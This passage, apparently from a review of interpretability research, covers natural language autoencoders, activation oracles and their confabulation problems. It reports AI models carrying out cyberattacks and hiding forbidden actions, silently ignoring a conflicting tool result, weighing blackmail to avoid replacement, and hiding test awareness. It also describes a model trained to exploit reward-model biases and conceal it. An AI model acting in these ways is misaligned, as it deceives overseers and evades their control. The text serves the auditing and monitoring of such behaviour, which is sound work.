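A circuit usually explains why a model gave one answer to one prompt. The explanation may not apply when the model words the same answer differently or produces the same word in another context. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completed with "during" and found no transcoder feature active on all twelve.

Cho, Roh and Kim (2026), in *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, start from many answers instead of a chosen one. They sampled 500 answers from Qwen3-8B to each of 300 ambiguous questions, and described every answer in two ways. A separate model turned its meaning into a vector. A second vector recorded how much each transcoder feature on the question's tokens contributed to the answer. For feature j and an answer of T tokens, this contribution is

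a[j] = (1/T) Σₜ hⱼ × ∂ℓₜ/∂hⱼ,

where hⱼ is the feature's activation and ℓₜ is the model's score for token t of the answer, minus the average score over the vocabulary. The derivative measures how fast that score changes with the feature.

The method then groups the answers by minimising

H + β[γ D(meaning) + (1 − γ) D(mechanism)].

H is the entropy of the grouping, which tends to grow with the number of groups. The two D terms measure how much the answers within a group differ in meaning and in mechanism. A larger β gives finer groups, and γ sets the weight of meaning relative to mechanism. Nobody has to choose an answer in advance. Mallavarapu and Gu also derive their style axes from sampled answers, but Cho and colleagues' method can separate answers that mean the same thing yet depend on different features.

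Cho and colleagues' groups had a lower combined difference than groupings by meaning alone or mechanism alone in 94% of settings. This is weak evidence, because their method minimises that combination directly and the alternatives don't. Steering is a better test, and they report that it supports a causal role for the features that characterise a group. However, the second vector measures only direct, linear effects, so it would probably miss a mechanism that works by redirecting attention, as harm pressure does. Cho and colleagues suggest using the groups to decide which circuits to trace, so the detailed tracing would still have to be done afterwards.

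### Two laboratories change their priorities

Circuit research once had the larger goal of breaking a whole network down into parts that people can understand. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from this goal. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) write in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that progress towards complete reverse-engineering had disappointed them. The errors in learned dictionaries showed no sign of disappearing, and models could compensate for removed parts, which made interventions hard to interpret. Most existing methods also worked poorly on the behaviours that now matter most, which involve large models, long reasoning and many actions in complex environments.

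Nanda and colleagues now choose a concrete task related to safety, try the simplest methods first, and judge a method by whether it helps. Their main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had shown no misaligned behaviour in a set of tests, partly because it recognised that they were tests. When the researchers subtracted a direction for this recognition from the activations, misaligned behaviour appeared in about 8% of cases. The best direction came from a single contrasting pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. Nanda and colleagues still consider sparse autoencoders useful for finding things nobody expected, and they don't argue that all work on complete reverse-engineering should stop. Cammarata, whose essay appeared ten months later, is much more optimistic about understanding whole networks through their own neurons.

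Anthropic announced a similar change in December 2026. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says that the team had moved away from complete decomposition over the past year, towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team is also studying how models think at other levels of abstraction. Lindsey attributes the change more to new needs than to disappointing methods. Claude and other models had carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators needed to know what had led to those decisions. The models' written reasoning was also becoming a less reliable guide. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so Anthropic wants monitors that read the activations directly.

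## Translating activations into text

A monitor would be easiest to use if it described each activation in plain English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train a language model to write such descriptions without labelled activations. Their natural language autoencoder (NLA) resembles a sparse autoencoder but compresses each activation into a short text instead of a few active dictionary entries.

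### Describing and rebuilding an activation

An NLA has two parts, which both start as copies of the model under study (the target model). The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description, with the activation h in place of one token's vector, and writes a text z. The reconstructor reads only z. It has just the layers up to the one that h came from, and it turns its own activation at the end of the text into an estimate R(z) of the original. Training minimises

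L = mean of ‖h − R(z)‖²

over activations from many texts, each scaled to length 1.

The reconstructor learns from this error directly. The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because its output consists of separate words and can't change by small amounts. In the version for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes the ones that lead to smaller errors more likely.

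This loss doesn't reward descriptions for being true, or even readable. The verbalizer and reconstructor could end up using a code that people can't read, or the verbalizer could copy out the original text. In some early runs, the descriptions did turn into gibberish while the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevent this with a warm start. They cut passages off at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 for the four or five features a language model would use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to write these summaries from the activation at the cut-off point, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. During later training, a penalty keeps the verbalizer's output close to this style.

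The warm start is a form of supervision, although no person labels anything. Claude receives the passage but not the activation, so its summaries are guesses about what the target model represents. The verbalizer is first trained to imitate those guesses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases.

They measure reconstruction by the fraction of variance explained,

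FVE = 1 − (mean ‖h − R(z)‖²) / (mean ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. Their NLAs typically scored 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end of training.

Much of that score may come from information about the last few words of the text. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a reconstructor on the last 12 tokens of the original text instead of a description. It scored 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for one of their NLAs on the same model. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a description contains anything a reader couldn't get from the nearby text.

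### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is also a language model that takes activations as input, but it answers questions about them. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained theirs on about a million examples with known answers. Some are questions about the hidden instructions behind a conversation, such as "What is the assistant's tone?". Others are yes/no questions from seven classification datasets, or tasks where the oracle predicts the tokens just before or after the activations. Only the token-prediction examples need no labels.

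The oracles could answer some questions unlike those in their training. In one test, 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B had each learned to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In another test, researchers finetuned models on facts about invented people and gave the oracle only the activations on "My name is" followed by a name. When asked for details such as the person's favourite food, the oracle was right about 14% of the time on open models and 35% on Claude 3.5 Haiku. On the open models, an untrained model was right about 5% of the time.

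Karvonen and colleagues warn that their oracles often guess wrong and aren't trained to express uncertainty. The question can also suggest its own answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained similar oracles and found that simple wording changes shifted the scores by up to 10%.

An NLA gives no such cue, and its descriptions can include things nobody thought to ask about. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. The NLA descriptions referred to Russian well before the answer began, even before the word "vodka" appeared in the message. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected faulty training data, and later found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer was still in the original language.

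### A tool call, a suspected test and a hidden objective

Anthropic used NLAs to audit Opus 4.6 before its release. In one case, a user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The NLA descriptions of its activations suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool and then relied on that answer.

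An attribution graph supported this account. A feature for numbers ending in 91, active on the original problem, influenced the answer more than a feature for numbers ending in 92, active on the tool's output. The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this to mean that the model registered the discrepancy without having planned to deceive. The graph doesn't test that interpretation, because it shows only where the number came from.

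A model that recognises a test may behave differently in ordinary use, so they also looked for cases in which Opus 4.6 recognised a test without mentioning it. In one scenario, the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. It declined, and its reasoning didn't mention a test, but one description included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

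To measure this, the researchers generated descriptions at 50 random tokens of each response, and a grading model checked each description for signs that the target model thought it was in a test. They flagged a transcript if at least one description showed such signs. This method flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the target model never mentioned a test. Among 50 ordinary coding conversations, it flagged two (4%), both about designing evaluations.

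The 5% threshold is not very reliable. With only 50 conversations, the true rate in ordinary use could plausibly be above 10%. Small grading errors also add up, because one flagged description is enough to flag a whole transcript. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, about 5% of transcripts would count as aware.

The results from changing the conditions are more convincing. Steering the model with a direction for "being tested" raised measured awareness on all six evaluations the researchers tried, and steering against it lowered awareness on all six. Making the prompts more realistic lowered measured awareness or left it unchanged on all eleven evaluations. In the blackmail scenario, the method found less awareness than the model openly expressed, so it does miss cases.

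The hardest test was an audit of a deliberately misaligned version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. It was trained on documents describing a fictional Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, which score answers during training. One supposed bias was a preference for recipes with chocolate. The model was then trained to exploit 47 of the biases and conceal this. An auditing agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting errors in reward models.

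Agents with an NLA could do this without any access to the training data. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help in any setup. In a typical success, the agent noticed chocolate in a recipe and then found descriptions that referred to known reward-model biases. Some descriptions named the Oxford study, although the NLA's own training text didn't include it. But when agents could search the documents from the first stage of training, they did well by searching alone, and the NLA gave no further improvement. The NLA also didn't significantly increase the number of individual biases they found.

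The set-up favoured the NLA in two ways. The researchers trained it on a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. Most of the other experiments used a layer two-thirds of the way through the network, and NLAs trained there described specific biases but not reward models. The verbalizer also started as a copy of the misaligned model, so it already had some knowledge of the Oxford study in its weights. An activation about chocolate might have been enough for it to recall the study. An auditor would benefit whether the verbalizer read the information from the activation or recalled it from its weights, but recall isn't evidence of what the activation contains. Running the same verbalizer on activations from an unmodified Haiku would help separate recall from reading the activation.

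### Whether a description is a self-report

An NLA description isn't strictly a self-report, because the verbalizer is a separate, retrained copy of the target model. It receives one of the target model's vectors and none of the conversation. In Lindsey's injection experiments, by contrast, the model that received the concept also wrote the report.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see this separation as an advantage. A deceptive model might lie about whether it suspects it is being tested, while training rewards the verbalizer for including whatever helps to rebuild the activation. A follow-up question also lets the model draw conclusions from the whole conversation that it may not have drawn at the time.

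Despite this separation, the descriptions can be inaccurate, because the verbalizer is a full language model and can fill gaps in what it reads from the activation with plausible inventions. It may also do little more than rewrite the text the target model was processing, an objection known as text inversion. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested this on twelve finetuned models that hinted at a secret word (moon, ship or snow) but never wrote it. Verbalizers trained on the original models stated the word at 14% to 27% of positions. They can't have copied the word from the text, but they might still have guessed it from any hints there.

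### Invented details

Researchers call such inventions confabulations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary text, and Claude Haiku 4.5 checked each claim in the descriptions against that text and found a substantial share false. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims about the general theme were right more often than names or quotations, and most false claims were related to the text. True claims were more likely than false ones to recur across descriptions from the last ten tokens of a text. The researchers therefore trust themes more than details, and repeated claims more than isolated ones.

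These heuristics are sensible, but the evidence for them comes only from claims about the text, which a reader can check anyway. Nobody has shown that they also work for claims about the model's reasoning. Repetition also doesn't protect against a verbalizer's own biases, such as a tendency to use a certain word whatever the activation contains.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of confabulation stayed roughly flat during training, even though deleting a true claim from a description usually hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) retrained NLAs for three open models and found that the rate rose. Reconstruction quality correlated with an index of unsupported claims and writing defects, with coefficients of 0.78 to 0.96. Many things change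 steadily during training, so these correlations alone don't show that better reconstruction causes more confabulation.

Lek and colleagues also tested the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. They found that 76% to 93% of the claims in the NLAs' descriptions were unsupported or contradicted by the original text. But another model could use the same descriptions to pick the text's true continuation from ten options at least 96.6% of the time. So a description can carry a lot of information about the text even when the text doesn't support most of its claims.

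### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that good reconstruction is the wrong evidence for an explanation. In their example, one part of a description identifies the activation by listing apologetic words it responds to, such as "sorry". The other part explains the activation's role by claiming that the model has decided to break bad news gently.

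If the first part is enough to rebuild the activation, deleting the second doesn't lower the score. Replacing the second part with a false explanation, for example that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only as far as the new words changed the rebuilt vector. A true explanation and a false one therefore get the same score if they lead to the same reconstruction.

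They apply this to the results on evaluation awareness. The experiments show that some internal state differs between tests and ordinary use, but that state could represent artificial prompts or benchmark formatting instead of a belief about being tested. The steering experiment doesn't rule this out. Its direction came from prompts that stated that a test was under way, so adding it could introduce the topic of testing and make the verbalizer write about tests whatever the model believed.

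The best reply comes from experiments that edit a description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number after a system prompt with a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number. They then edited the description at one token of the formula so that it said even numbers were penalised. They rebuilt the activation from both the original and edited descriptions, and steered the model with the difference between the two results. The model gave odd numbers more often than when it was steered with a random vector. Šekrst and Geld accept that this shows a causal connection, but point out that the difference might act like a new instruction and needn't correspond to a belief the model already had.

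They propose separating the two kinds of claim in every description and marking untested explanations as hypotheses. They also suggest editing explanations and steering with the difference as an easy test. By their own argument, this test is weak because a successful edit may only show that the new words can influence the model. Ablating the original state on ordinary inputs would be a stronger test.

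The argument matters least when a description leads to independent evidence, as with the untranslated training data. It matters most for hidden motives, because there is no known answer for a released model to check the description against.

### How much the reconstruction depends on each claim

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) changed each of 1,517 specific claims from the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B to a false alternative and checked whether the reconstruction got worse. It got noticeably worse for only about 2% of them. Dingeto calls this a lower bound, because a similar check detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If the main test missed claims at the same rate, the true share would still be only about 7%. Paraphrasing the descriptions hardly affected the reconstruction, but masking their content words ruined it, so the reconstruction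 score seems to depend mostly on the general subject.

He also trained small NLAs on synthetic stories whose contents he knew exactly. In all five standard runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed a private code. To give a made-up example, the verbalizer might write "mirror" whenever the story contained a lamp, and the reconstructor would learn to treat "mirror" as "lamp". A new reconstructor that had never seen the verbalizer's output relied on the coded claims 8% to 23% of the time, compared with 53% to 89% for the original.

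Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of hidden codes, because paraphrasing their descriptions or translating them into French barely reduced the reconstruction score. But "mirror" keeps its meaning when paraphrased or translated, so these tests would probably miss this kind of code.

Dingeto's remedy is to train the target model with small linear classifiers that keep chosen facts easy to decode from its activations. In the synthetic stories, new verbalizers then stated those facts correctly almost every time, without codes. On Pythia-160M, a small pretrained model, they did so 44% to 46% of the time, compared with almost never in the control. This remedy requires choosing the facts in advance and retraining the model, so it loses most of the advantage of needing no labels.

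### Changing how NLAs learn

Lek and colleagues instead change the loss. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. A description that narrows this to left or right is informative, but the average of those two directions is zero, the same as the average of all four. The reconstructor's best guess therefore doesn't improve, and the description earns no extra reward. In their Flow-NLA, the reconstructor also sees a noisy copy of the activation and learns to remove the noise. If the noisy copy could have come from either "right" or "up", the description rules out "up". The verbalizer earns more reward when its description makes the noise easier to remove.

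The table compares the released NLAs with the two kinds that Lek and colleagues trained. A claim is unsupported if the text contradicts it or doesn't support it. Accuracy measures how well a judge could answer questions about the text from the description alone.

| Model | NLA | Unsupported claims | Accuracy | Writing defects per description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Released | 92.6% | 79.4% | 2.45 |
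| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary loss | 83.7% | 79.7% | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 71.9% | 80.3% | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Released | 83.1% | 84.7% | 1.78 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Ordinary loss | 77.8% | 84.2% | 1.38 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Flow-NLA | 60.8% | 83.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Ordinary loss | 81.3% | 77.5% | 1.50 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Flow-NLA | 72.8% | 78.4% | 0.75 |

Flow-NLA had fewer unsupported claims on every model without much change in accuracy, but most of its claims were still unsupported. It was also slightly worse on two of the three models at showing whether the target model would answer a request, refuse it or ask for clarification.

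Bazzani and Mossing made other changes and tested them on tasks closer to an auditor's work. Their verbalizer reads 28 layers of Qwen3-8B instead of one, along with a weighted average of activations from earlier tokens. For the last 50 rounds of training, a Claude model also rewards true claims and penalises false ones. Together, these changes improved most test results. When they rewarded accuracy throughout training, the descriptions contained fewer false claims, mainly because they became vague.

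One task was to infer an author's age group or native language, or the period of a book. With almost all of the 32 wordings of the question, Qwen3-8B did better when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text itself. The descriptions apparently brought out knowledge that direct questions did not. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone, so an auditor with a stronger model may need an NLA less for such questions.

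Another task was to tell whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer or whether the model would have made the same mistake without it. None of the changes helped. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances.

More training didn't always help. All the scores rose during the first 100 of 500 rounds. After that, the descriptions became worse at revealing a book's period or the method behind a mathematical answer, even though reconstruction kept improving. A developer who stopped training when reconstruction was best could therefore end up with a less useful NLA.

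NLAs are also slow, since each activation needs a description of up to about 500 tokens. Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging activations over a stretch of text and describing the average. Averaging made it easier to detect passages where Qwen had invented information, provided the stretch was no longer than the passage. But it made secret words harder to find, because they showed up mainly at the start of the model's reply.

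### Translating a difference

A verbalizer can also describe the difference between two activations. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, ran the same input x through a finetuned model and its original, and gave the verbalizer

Δ(x) = h_finetuned(x) − h_original(x).

The instruction shift in MAG has the same form, but it compares two prompts in one model.

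The verbalizers had been trained only on whole activations, so the researchers first tested whether they could describe sums and differences of activations. In one example, the researchers subtracted the activation on "man" from the one on "king" and added the one on "woman". With activations taken at the words themselves, 80% to 87% of the descriptions contained the expected word ("queen" in this example), and almost none contained the subtracted word. In cases where the added word never produced the expected word by itself, the figure was still 77% to 82%.

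For each of four open models, they then used 20 finetuned versions, each trained to conceal a different word. The inputs were 20 neutral prompts, such as a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist. The researchers generated four descriptions of each difference and counted a success if any contained the secret word. By this measure, they recovered the word for most of the finetuned models.

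The most informative positions were in the chat template and the system prompt, before the user's prompt. The finetuned model hasn't written anything at that point, so a verbalizer has no hints from which to guess the word. Finding the word there is better evidence against text inversion than finding it mid-conversation.

Single descriptions succeeded much less often. With Qwen2.5-7B, they contained the right word 9.2% of the time across all positions, on seven test words. Blasi Núñez and colleagues then trained the NLA further on other differences, with a bonus for naming the correct word. This raised the rate to 35.8%, while the rates for wrong secret words mostly stayed below 2%. On Gemma-3-12B, the same approach raised the rate for the right word only from 5.9% to 10.0%. The bonus also requires labels, because someone has to know the right word for each training example.

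Descriptions of differences need a control for words the verbalizer favours. "Book" appeared in the descriptions of 40% of the Qwen differences where it wasn't the secret word, so Blasi Núñez and colleagues recommend comparing descriptions across several finetuned models. The length of the difference also needs checking, because an NLA rescales every vector to the same length. A tiny difference that is mostly noise can therefore get as confident a description as a large one.

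The method did less well on three Qwen models finetuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports. An auditing agent used the descriptions to work out what the finetuning had changed, and its conclusions averaged 2.67 out of 5. The grade was 3.18 with an activation oracle given the same kind of activation difference, 3.55 with a method that combines token readouts with steering, and 1.80 for an agent that could only question the models. The NLA descriptions usually began with the genre and format of a text and mentioned topics such as unconventional investing only in passing, so the agent often missed them. The warm start probably caused this, because its prompt asked Claude to consider style and genre.

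Nobody in these studies translated an instruction shift into text, but a description of MAG's verdict contrast for the desert question might help show whether the contrast is about deserts or about answering "yes". The released NLAs read earlier layers than MAG does, so the researcher would first have to recompute the contrast at the NLA's layer.
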